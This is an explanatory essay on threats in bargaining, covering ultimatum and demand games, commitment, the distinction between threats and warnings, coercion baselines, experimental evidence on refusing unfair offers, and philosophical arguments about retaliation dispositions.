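# Refusing and punishing threats in bargaining

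## What is a threat in bargaining, and why would anyone give in to one?

In bargaining, parties settle how to divide something that they can have, or have in full, only if they agree. A threat in bargaining is an announcement that one party will do something harmful to both sides unless the other complies. The threatened party usually loses less by giving in than by standing firm. So an agent (a person, a firm, a state, a computer program) that always chooses the smaller loss will give in, and anyone who knows that about it has a reason to threaten it. Some agents instead refuse the demand or retaliate, and accept the larger loss. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

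Suppose two agents have 10 units of some good to divide. Neither has a better claim than the other, so 5 each is fair. One of them, the proposer, has irreversibly committed to demanding 8. The other, the responder, can accept the remaining 2 or leave both with nothing. The case for giving in is simply that 2 is more than nothing. This case is stronger than it looks, and explaining why takes a little game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

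### Three ways to divide ten units

Game theorists would call the example an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They play once, with no counteroffers. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* describes the same structure in a used-car sale. The only seller in town values the car at $5,000 and the only buyer values it at $8,000, so a sale creates $3,000 of value to share. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that value, equivalent to 1 unit out of 10. The buyer has to be stubborn because nothing else rules out a higher offer, whereas the rules of the ultimatum game prevent the proposer from making a second one.

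In the Nash demand game, both players demand a share at the same time, and each gets its demand only if the two add up to no more than the total. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, illustrates the game with a resource of 10 and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7. The payoffs below use demands of 2, 5 and 8 instead, to match the example above, and list the row player's share first.

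| | Other demands 2 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Demand 5** | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a version with the same 10 units, each player either insists on 8 or gives way. If both give way, they get 5 each. If only one insists, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing.

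Theorists predict what players will do in such games by starting from the best response, which is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, holding fixed what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In the demand game, 5 against 5 is an equilibrium, because a player who demanded 8 instead would get nothing, and one who demanded 2 would get 3 less. The pair 8 against 2 is also an equilibrium, because if the player demanding 2 asked for 5 instead, the demands would total 13 and both players would get nothing. The table therefore has three equilibria, two of them unequal, and O'Connor finds the same pattern with demands of 3, 5 and 7.

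Chicken has the two lopsided equilibria but not the fair one, because a player who expects the other to give way does better to insist. It also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If each insists with probability 0.6, the average payoff is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 from insisting and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 from giving way, so neither has a reason to change. They crash 36% of the time, and each averages well under the 5 it could have had from an even split.

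### Why the responder takes the 2

The ultimatum game has a feature that the other two lack: the responder already knows the proposal when it chooses. Its plan therefore has to contain an answer to every proposal that might come. One can work out the best plan by starting at the end. The proposer has asked for 8. Accepting pays 2 and refusing pays 0, so a responder who looks only at consequences from now on accepts. The same comparison comes out the same way for an offer of 1, or of any positive amount. A proposer who can foresee this has no reason to offer more than the minimum, which in whole units means keeping 9. (The proposer in the example, with its 8, is leaving something on the table.)

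Yudkowsky attributes this answer to causal decision theory, the standard account on which an agent should choose the act that causes the best results. Accepting $1 makes the responder $1 richer than refusing would, and nothing else is at stake in a game the two play only once.

Now consider a different pair of plans, in which the proposer offers 5 and the responder accepts 5 or more and refuses anything less. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own plan. The proposer keeps 5 by offering 5. It would keep only 4 if it offered 6, and it would get nothing if it offered less than 5, because the responder would refuse. The responder gets 5 by accepting. It would gain nothing by dropping its plan to refuse lower offers, because the proposer doesn't make one.

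But the fair split depends entirely on a part of the responder's plan that the responder would not want to carry out. Theorists rule such cases out with a stricter test. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onward, and a pair of plans is subgame perfect if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. One subgame here begins after an offer of 2. The responder plans to refuse, but refusing yields 0 and accepting yields 2, so the plan fails the test and the lopsided outcome remains.

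The looser test accepts far too many outcomes, so the stricter test isn't necessarily flawed for rejecting the fair outcome and keeping the greedy one. By the same reasoning, "Offer 9, and refuse anything less than 9" is also a Nash equilibrium, though here the responder is the greedy one. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about treating refusal as a useful kind of irrationality: an agent throwing a tantrum for effect could as easily hold out for $9 as for $5. Anyone who defends refusing a share of 2 has to explain why the line falls at 5 rather than at 9.

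The stricter test also assumes that the responder makes a fresh decision once it sees the offer. If the responder could irrevocably commit to an answer beforehand, there would be no later decision to test.

### Commitment

A commitment limits one's own later choices in a way that others can find out about. The standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army is worse off in one respect, since it can no longer retreat, but an enemy that sees the smoke knows it now faces opponents who have to fight.

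Both parts of the definition matter. Announcing that one will stand firm does not commit one to doing so. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that saying one will go to war does not make it true, and that even when it is true, saying so doesn't always make others believe it. In a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*, he says the threatener therefore has to rearrange or display its own incentives, so that others can see it would want to carry out the threat when the time came.

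Suppose the players dividing the 10 units can keep talking after a refusal. A proposer that only says "8 or nothing" is bluffing, because once the responder has refused, settling for 5 beats walking away with 0. So the proposer gives a deposit of 8 to a third party, who will keep it if the proposer ever accepts less than 8. Settling for 5 would now leave the proposer at −3, and settling for 7 would leave it at −1, so it does better to walk away with 0. A deposit of 6 would be too small, because the proposer would still net 1 by settling for 7, and a patient responder could hold out for 3. If the responder knows about the deposit of 8, its best response is to take 2. If it doesn't know, it holds out for 5 and they both get nothing.

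Moving first is an advantage here because the responder adapts. In the demand game, where both players choose at once, a player who asks for 8 risks that the other will ask for too much. If that player can visibly commit to 8 beforehand, the other does best to ask only for what is left, so the first player gets the equilibrium it likes best. The commitment exploits the responder's readiness to make the best of any demand. Against a responder that asks for 5 no matter what, it earns 0. If both players can commit, each wants to do so before the other, which is how commitment races begin.

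Threats are also attractive to those who make them because, as *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out, a successful threat never has to be carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept. A proposer who buys the responder's agreement with a side payment of 1 has to pay it every time, while a threat costs the proposer nothing as long as the responder always gives in.

### Threats and warnings

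In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings by whether carrying them out would also be worse for the speaker. When someone says that he will do X unless you do Y, he is giving a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of you.

One of his illustrations closely resembles the running example. He imagines people who can read each other's dispositions and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He announces that he will not co-operate in a joint venture unless he gets the largest share, and the others give it to him because refusing would be worse for them.

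Whether "8 or nothing" is a threat depends on the proposer's alternatives. If it has no other partner, walking away means losing the 5 it could have had from a fair deal, so the demand is a threat. If someone else would gladly let it have 8, the same demand is a warning, and the responder would be foolish to treat the two the same way. A responder known to refuse threats gives a proposer a reason not to make one, since after a refusal the proposer must either hurt itself by carrying out the threat or back down, but a proposer who would leave anyway has no such reason to keep quiet.

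Real cases, such as strikes, are harder to classify. When workers say they will stop work unless their pay rises, they are making a threat if they would lose wages they can't recover, but giving a warning if they have better jobs waiting elsewhere. If they expect to lose a month's wages but win them back through the raise, the classification depends on the period over which gains and losses are counted. The same is true for any threatener with a reputation to keep up, because carrying out the threat hurts them now but may benefit them later.

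A tax demand can also be either a warning or a threat. A fine brings the state money, so "pay or we fine you" is a warning. Prison may cost the state more than the unpaid tax, so "pay or we jail you" looks like a threat, at least if we consider only that one case.

Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings by what the speaker would have reason to do if the other party refused. A kidnapper who sends a ransom note is making a threat if he would gain nothing by killing the hostage and would risk a heavier sentence. If killing would suit him, perhaps because the hostage could identify him, he is only giving a warning. The word "warning" sounds wrong for something so vile, but it applies here because a wicked person can have reasons of that sort too.

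### Worse than what?

This account is incomplete without a baseline for "worse for you", meaning the situation that the threatened outcome is compared with. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly in a literature on coercion that goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they share one form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*: "I will bring about C if and only if you do A." A robber will hurt you if you keep your wallet, and a salesman will give you a holiday if you pay for it. We can distinguish them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Keeping your wallet and getting hurt is worse than what normally happens, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer, because keeping your money and getting no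 holiday is normal.

With the 10 units, the outcome the responder likes less is refusing and getting nothing. If the 10 units exist only once the two agree, the responder had nothing before the proposer spoke, so "take 2 or nothing" is an offer, though a stingy one. If the two have already earned the 10 units together, and people in their position normally split evenly, the responder could count on 5, and the proposer is threatening to take that away. The payoffs are identical in both versions, so they can't show whether the proposer is making an offer or a threat.

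Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave can expect a beating anyway, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one.

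That rule can also give the opposite result. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Nozick calls this a threat, even assuming that the supplier morally should not supply drugs at all, so here the usual course of events sets the baseline.

The slave example shows that custom alone can't settle whether a proposal is a threat. *Coercion* (2026) reports another objection, from Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer. Preference alone doesn't work either. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences settle every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so cutting off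 people who don't pay their bills would count as coercion. Alan Wertheimer's moral test seems to fare better. Under this test, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, often because it would violate a right. It is coercive if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. However, one can't apply the test without first settling who is entitled to what.

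Whether the ransom note looks like an offer depends on the starting point used to judge the family's position. The kidnapper already holds the hostage when he writes, so from that moment "pay and I'll release her" improves the family's position and looks like an offer. Measured from the day before the kidnapping, it no longer does. David Zimmerman's account of coercive offers fits this case. He counts an offer as coercive when the person making it is actively keeping the recipient out of a better situation, like an employer who offers a pittance to a castaway while preventing anyone from building boats.

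Whether the strike and the tax demand count as threats depends on what each side is entitled to. If the old contract still binds the workers, a walkout takes away something the firm could count on. If the contract has run out, they are only declining to sell their labour at the old price. Someone who thinks a tax is just will say the citizen had no claim to the money, while someone who thinks it unjust will see the demand as robbery. In the running example, the baseline is assumed to be an even split, but in other cases the parties often disagree about what the baseline is.

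### Concede, refuse, retaliate

In the original game, the responder can concede, accepting the demand and taking what is left, or refuse, rejecting the demand and bearing the loss that follows. In real life, it can usually also retaliate, giving up something of its own to inflict an additional loss on the proposer. Suppose the responder can spend 1 unit of its own to destroy 3 units the proposer held before the game.

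| Answer to the demand for 8 | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 8 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse and retaliate | −3 | −1 |

Refusing an offer is already a kind of punishment. O'Connor describes it as costly punishment, since the second player lowers her own payoff in order to lower the first player's. The greedier the offer, the less the responder loses by refusing it and the more the proposer loses. If the responder turns down a share of 2, she loses 2 and the proposer loses 8, while if she turns down a share of 4, she loses 4 and the proposer loses 6. Retaliation has no such built-in link to the size of the offer, because the responder's loss depends on what weapons she has. A responder who considers only future consequences has even less reason to retaliate than to refuse, since retaliating leaves her with −1 and refusing without retaliating leaves her with 0.

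A threat to do harm also changes what someone loses by refusing. A responder who turns down 2 units gets nothing, but a family that refuses to pay a ransom may lose far more than the ransom. The kidnapper can make that loss as large as he likes, up to the limit of what he can credibly do.

### Is a policy of retaliation itself a threat?

Suppose the responder speaks first and announces, "If you ask for more than 5, I will destroy 3 units of yours." This is a threat by Parfit's definition because carrying it out would make both worse off. The responder would lose 1 and the proposer 3. The milder announcement, "If you ask for more than 5, I will refuse", is also a threat, because by refusing the responder would lose 2 and make the proposer lose 8.

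This would not have troubled Parfit. He allows that some threats are defensive, made to protect oneself from aggression, and adds that anyone known to carry out threats would be tempted to use that reputation for other purposes. His own answer to threat-fulfillers is the threat-ignorer, who disregards threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. Nobody who could see this disposition would bother to threaten him. Ignoring a bomber's threats is more innocent than threatening back, since the threat-ignorer asks only to be left alone. But in a dispute over shares, the two are almost the same. A responder that ignores "8 or nothing" keeps holding out for more than 2, and if it is known to hold out for 5, it is in effect threatening "5 or nothing".

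We have to use the baseline to tell the defender from the aggressor, because their announcements can take the same form. A responder that refuses probably passes Wertheimer's test, since the proposer has no right to its agreement and can get 5 by asking for 5. Retaliation is harder to defend because it leaves the proposer with less than it had before anyone spoke, so it needs a further justification, such as a right to punish.

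An agent designed to punish every threat would have to punish another agent for announcing the same rule, and the two could ruin each other even if neither had asked for more than 5. The rule therefore has to single out threats that back unfair demands, and it then works only as well as the two sides agree on what is fair. A proposer that did four-fifths of the work and believes it is owed 8 will see "5 or nothing" as extortion.

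## Do people turn down unfair offers at a cost to themselves?

Many people do, but the share depends heavily on who is playing and how much money is at stake. Most of the evidence comes from ultimatum games between strangers who play for real money and never meet again, so a responder who refuses an offer can't expect to recover the loss later.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first such experiment in Germany at the end of the 1970s and published it in 1982. In 21 pairs, a proposer divided 4 or 10 German marks. The economist Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the average offer was 37% of the money and that seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When experienced players played a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of those 21 offers.

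Even a selfish proposer might make a generous offer for fear of a refusal, so the refusals are harder to explain than the generous offers. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, add that responders refuse low offers far too often for mistakes or confusion to be the cause. They report that proposers usually offer 40–50% of the total, which responders almost always accept, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%.

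*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled the results of 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of all offers. Most of the offers were close to fair, so the refusal rate for greedy demands can't be read from that 16% and has to be calculated from refusals at each offer size.

### Farmers, students and islanders

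The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the same games in 15 societies, most of them small farming, herding or foraging communities. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept, so the experimenters also learned how they would answer offers that proposers rarely made. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* compares two of the groups, farmers in Kenya and students in the United States. The table restates the refusal rates for a total of 10 units and adds what a proposer would earn on average from each offer.

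| Offer | Farmers who refuse | Proposer's average against farmers | Students who refuse | Proposer's average against students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.8 | 35% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 48% | 3.6 | 15% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 5.8 | 10% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 |

Against the farmers, demanding 8 is a terrible idea. A proposer who cares only about money does best by offering 4, and that was the farmers' most common offer. Against the students, greed pays. More than a third of them gave up 2 units rather than let the proposer have 8, and yet a proposer who demanded 8 would still have earned slightly more on average than one who asked for 5. Their refusals cost both sides money without quite removing the reason to be greedy. (They would have had to refuse the demand 37.5% of the time to do that.)

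CORE Econ reports that people in rural Missouri refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did, and that nearly every proposer in rural Missouri offered half. The Kenyan farmers' refusals therefore don't show that Kenyans care more about fairness than Americans.

In some places, people refuse almost no offers. Henrich (2000) ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who offered about a quarter of the money on average and accepted nearly every offer. Among the Tsimane, a people of about 8,000 in Bolivia, proposers offered 37% on average and no responder refused. Henrich and Henrich found in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most people in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji were willing to accept an offer of zero, although proposers there still made fairly equal offers. So fear of refusal can't be the only thing that keeps offers fair. A study of 21 communities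 of the Pahari Korwa, foragers and farmers in central India, also failed to find higher offers where responders would refuse low ones, as one would expect if fear of refusal alone kept offers fair.

In Papua New Guinea, on the other hand, responders often refused offers of *more* than half. CORE Econ suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or didn't want the social debt that comes with a large gift.

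Henrich and colleagues also tested whether people will pay to punish a greedy division that does them no harm. In their third-party punishment game, one player divides a sum with a second player, who has no say. A third player holds half that sum and can spend some of it to punish the divider. With 10 units to divide, the third player would hold 5 and could pay 1 to take 3 from the divider, the same costs as in the earlier example of retaliation. In all 15 societies some people paid to punish, and they did so more often when the division was more unequal, but the amount of punishment varied widely. Societies that punished more also tended to share more generously, though the Fijian villagers, who shared a good deal and punished little, were something of an exception.

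### Refusing a month's income

Turning down a fifth of 10 marks costs a person only 2 marks. If people refused unfair offers only when they had so little to lose, we could learn little from their refusals about strikes, ransoms or wars.

For a long time, the evidence suggested that the size of the sum hardly mattered. American experiments that raised it from $10 to $100 found no significant change in offers or refusals. Lisa Cameron raised the stakes much further in Indonesia, where she could afford to offer three times what the average participant spent in a month. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), she reports that responders were more willing to accept a given percentage when the sum was larger, but proposers offered about the same share as they did with smaller sums.

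Proposers playing for large sums rarely make very low offers, so researchers had few chances to see whether anyone would refuse them. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) therefore designed their game to nudge proposers towards unfair offers. They ran it in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, with totals ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees.

The villagers refused offers much less often when the sums were very large. According to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders turned down more than a quarter of offers when the total was about a month's income, but only one offer in 24 when it was about a year's income. Refusals fell even though proposers offered a smaller percentage as the total grew.

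Twenty-four offers is a small sample, and the nudge makes the proposers' behaviour hard to generalise from. The responders' behaviour is more informative. When the total was a month's income, refusing a fifth of it meant giving up about six days' earnings, and a sizeable minority still refused. When the total was a year's income, refusing a fifth meant giving up more than two months' earnings, and almost nobody did. Some people will therefore refuse an unfair offer even when it costs them a substantial sum, but most people will give up only so much, which helps anyone who can make a large enough threat.

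### Inequality or intentions?

One explanation is that people dislike ending up with less than someone else. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned this idea into a formula. When a responder gets less than the proposer, its satisfaction is

own share − α × (proposer's share − own share),

where α measures how much it minds being behind. Accepting 2 out of 10 gives 2 − 6α, while refusing gives 0, since both then have nothing. A responder with α above ⅓ therefore refuses. In general, the smallest share it will accept is α/(1 + 2α) of the total. That is a third of the total when α is 1, and it approaches a half, without ever passing it, as α grows. The model thus has a built-in reason for holding out for something close to 5 but not for 9.

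The formula doesn't explain the results from the Indian villages, though. It sets the smallest acceptable *share*, so multiplying every sum by 1,000 should not change which shares people accept. It also can't explain why people in Papua New Guinea refused generous offers. The full model adds a term for people who dislike being ahead, but Fehr and Schmidt assume that this dislike is too weak to make anyone refuse a larger share.

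A more serious difficulty is that the formula takes account only of who ends up with what. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders do the same. They gave each proposer only two options. One was always to keep 8 and offer 2, while the other varied from game to game. Responders refused the offer of 2 at these rates:

| The proposer's other option | Responders who refuse the offer of 2 |
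|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| None (both options were keep 8, offer 2) | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer 0 | 9% |

Accepting gave the responder 2 in every row, and refusing gave both players nothing, so the four rates would be the same if people cared only about the result. Responders refused almost five times as often when the proposer had passed up an even split as when the only alternative was for the proposer to keep everything, so they were judging the proposer's intentions. The 18% who refused when the proposer had no choice can't have been punishing a bad intention, so dislike of inequality probably accounts for some refusals too.

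van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, report a similar pattern for a split of 9 to 1, which responders accept more readily if it comes about by chance or if the rules force the proposer to make unfair offers.

The 1982 paper also includes a second game, which people seldom discuss. The proposer sorts five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the responder picks one. Every chip is worth 2 to the proposer. To the responder, a black chip is worth 2 and a white one only 1. If the proposer separates the colours, taking the black pile gives the responder 10 and the proposer 18, while taking the white pile gives the responder 9 and the proposer 10. So by giving up 1, the responder can reduce the proposer's payoff by 8, a far better rate than in the ultimatum game. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone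 with α above 1/7 should take the white pile, which includes everybody who would refuse 2 out of 10. Yet the selfish prediction was much more accurate in this game than in the ultimatum game. van Damme and colleagues think this is partly because the players had to calculate to see that the division was unfair. If so, people punish greedy demands when they look greedy, and a proposer that can hide its share in a complicated deal may be able to take more without being punished.

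### Refusals that don't hurt the proposer

If responders refuse offers to punish the proposer, they should stop when refusing no longer does so. *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2009) reports an experiment in which one proposer faced two responders. If one refused, the other could still accept, and the proposer would keep their share. Individual responders refused less often than in the ordinary one-responder game, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the total to 26%. This fits both a dislike of inequality and a wish to punish, since a responder who refuses may get nothing while the proposer still gets their share because the other responder accepts.

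In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses its own share but can't punish the proposer, who still keeps the 8. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate stayed about the same when the proposer would never learn of the refusal.

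Refusals in the impunity game are hard to reconcile with the explanations so far. Refusing leaves the proposer with 8 and reduces the responder's share from 2 to 0, so someone who dislikes being behind should accept. Refusing doesn't hurt the proposer, so it isn't revenge, and in the private version it isn't a message either. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger commits people to refusing, whatever the immediate consequences, and that this commitment benefits them over time by protecting their integrity and reputation.

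The result is open to dispute. In an earlier impunity experiment, Bolton and Zwick (1995), in *Anonymity versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that responders accepted almost every low offer. Even in Yamagishi and colleagues' data, refusals fell by about half when refusing no longer hurt the proposer. These findings suggest that hurting the proposer matters to many responders and that some would refuse even without that effect, but the size of the second group is unclear.

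### Status and habit

Those people may be protecting their standing. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues compared how people behaved in several games. They found no correlation between refusing low offers and sharing money or repaying trust, though we would expect one if refusals expressed a general taste for fairness. The participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused because they didn't want to accept an inferior position. This explanation also fits the impunity game, where taking the 2 can feel like submission even though nobody is watching. But it relies partly on people's accounts of their own motives, which aren't always reliable.

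Responders may also refuse out of habit. Outside the laboratory, people usually deal with the same partners again, and someone who accepts 2 today may be offered 2 tomorrow. They may keep refusing low offers in a game where doing so has no use. Habit would explain why refusals differ so much from place to place. Güth and Kocher also note that chimpanzees come closer to the selfish prediction than people do, and that experiments with children tend to show higher offers and less conflict as the children get older, though the results are mixed.

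A habit of refusing anything below a fixed share would not explain the rest of the evidence, however. Responders change their answers when the proposer had other options, when a rival responder is present and when the sums become enormous. One can reply that the habit is itself sensitive to all those things, since they matter in ordinary life too, but then it is difficult to think of a result that would count against it. (How such habits or emotions could have evolved is a separate question.)

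People also adjust what they consider fair. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. According to Güth and Kocher, hardly anyone then split the money equally. The responder's share was around a third, in line with the prices the two had paid. An even split is the natural baseline when the money is a windfall, as in most of these experiments, but much less so once one side has a claim to more.

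### Punishing the generous

People who are willing to punish others may not direct the punishment at the greedy. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, using 16 groups of participants around the world. Participants played in fours, and each began a round with 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so each token contributed gained the group 0.6 but lost the contributor 0.6. After seeing what the others had given, players could spend a token to reduce another player's total by three.

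In places such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished those who gave less than they did. In others, including Athens and Muscat, players also heavily punished those who gave as much as they did or more. Revenge is a likely motive, because free-riders who were punished can guess that the generous players were responsible. This kind of punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of behavior such as tax evasion and where the rule of law was weak. In some of these groups, the chance to punish did not raise contributions.

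Players in the game could punish anyone for any reason, unlike players bargaining over 10 units. The danger applies mainly to retaliation, because the greediest proposers always lose the most from a refusal.

### When fairness discourages investment

When someone refuses an offer, both sides lose the money they were bargaining over. Refusals can also discourage people from investing. Economists speak of a hold-up when someone avoids a worthwhile investment for fear that a partner will take the gains in later bargaining. For example, an employer may not buy better machines if the workers could then strike for so much of the extra profit that the employer would lose money on the purchase.

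An experiment with 96 people at a British university reproduced this problem. Before making an offer, each of 48 proposers chose between two games. In one, the pair divided 200 tokens, and the proposer got 40 if the responder refused. In the other, they divided 240, but the proposer got nothing after a refusal. Choosing the larger total was an investment, because the proposer gave up the 40 tokens they would have kept after a refusal in order to add 40 to the total. If responders would accept any offer, every proposer should have invested, offered the minimum of 20 and kept 220, but only 22 of the 48 invested.

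The proposers' caution about investing made sense. Suppose a proposer offers 40% of the amount at stake (the total minus the proposer's safety net) and the responder accepts 80% of the time, which is roughly what happened. A proposer who invests offers 96, keeps 144 if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, for an average of 115. One who doesn't invest offers 64, keeps 136 if the responder accepts and gets 40 otherwise, for an average of 117.

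Responders could have prevented the problem by settling for less after a proposer invested, but the lowest offers they would accept were about the same whether the proposer had chosen the larger total or the experimenters had imposed it. Forty-two outsiders with no money at stake also ignored the investment when they judged which offers a responder should accept, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. This is surprising given the finding that responders care about a proposer's intentions. People seem to notice a greedy choice when it concerns their own share but give little credit for an earlier choice that made the shares larger.

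The size of the effect depends on the token amounts. With 250 tokens instead of 240, investing would have been slightly more profitable than not investing, on the same assumptions. Much of the effect also came from proposers not knowing what their partner would accept. About a third of the responders would have accepted 20 tokens, while others held out for far more. A proposer who knew its partner's minimum would have earned more by investing if that minimum was less than half.

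## Can it be rational to refuse when refusing costs more than giving in?

Someone who refuses an offer of 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 units. But a reputation for refusing such offers may be worth more than that, because a proposer who expects a refusal has a reason to offer more. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this advantage makes the refusal itself rational, or only makes it useful to be someone who refuses.

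If refusing a demand builds a reputation that brings better offers later, refusing isn't really worse overall than giving in. The hard case is a demand that comes once, from a stranger, with nobody else watching.

### The argument from dispositions

A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way. The argument for refusing goes like this:

1. An agent that others know to refuse threats receives fewer of them, and on the whole does better than an agent that others know to give in.
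2. It is rational to acquire a disposition if having it makes one's life go better.
3. So it is rational to become an agent that refuses threats.
4. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
5. So when a threat comes anyway, it is rational to refuse it, even though giving in would cost less.

Premise 1 depends on how well others can tell whether the agent will refuse. Suppose a proposer demands 8 of 10 from a responder it thinks will concede, but only 5 from one it thinks will refuse. It judges correctly with probability d. A refuser gets 5 when judged correctly and nothing otherwise, because it rejects the demand for 8, so it averages 5d. A conceder gets 2 when judged correctly and 5 otherwise, so it averages 5 − 3d. The refuser does better only if d is above 5/8. If proposers are right 90% of the time, refusers average 4.5 and conceders 2.3, but if proposers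 are right only 55% of the time, conceders do better.

Someone would do better still by looking like a refuser but giving in whenever threatened. The philosopher David Gauthier, who did most to develop the argument, replied that people are too "translucent" to keep up this pretence reliably. His critic Derek Parfit doubted this but granted it for the sake of argument, since he thought Gauthier's reasoning failed anyway.

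Premise 2 is less controversial. Acquiring a disposition is an act, so even someone who judges every act by its consequences should acquire one if doing so is beneficial. But it can be hard to do. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a rich man who will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. In the morning you will have no reason to drink it, and if you already know that, it's hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. An agent resolving to refuse threats has the same problem. If it believes that refusing would be irrational when the time came, it may be unable to form the resolution just by deciding to. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4.

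### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Gauthier developed his defence of premise 4 using the case of nuclear deterrence, where a disposition can be very useful even though acting on it can be disastrous. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) made the puzzle famous. A country can probably prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, but a bluff won't work. It wants to minimise harm to everyone, and if the attack comes anyway, retaliating will only add to the harm. So the country does best to intend to retaliate, even though it would do badly to carry out that intention.

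In 1984 Gauthier argued that carrying out a threat to retaliate can be rational even when it costs more than giving in. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the reasoning in steps. One can't rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational, because it makes an attack less likely. Therefore retaliating must be rational too. On this view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt, provided the agent allowed for the situation when adopting it. For example, a responder that resolved to refuse anything below 5 knew that somebody might still demand 8, and judged the resolution worth having despite that risk, so it had already taken such a demand into account.

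But one can run the same reasoning backwards. Someone who starts out convinced that retaliating is irrational will conclude that one can't rationally intend it. MacIntosh also reports an objection from Mark Vorobej that accepts Gauthier's standard, that acts should follow the best disposition, and turns it against him. A retaliatory disposition is best before the attack, but a peaceful one is best afterwards, since there is nothing left to deter. By Gauthier's standard, the country should then switch and hold its fire. Gauthier could answer that an agent does better if it never reconsiders, because nobody fears one that does. But that reason applies only before the attack, and afterwards the agent does better if it reconsiders.

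Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, rejected premise 4. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis thought it was unfortunate, but not inconsistent, that a right act might cause a wrong one.

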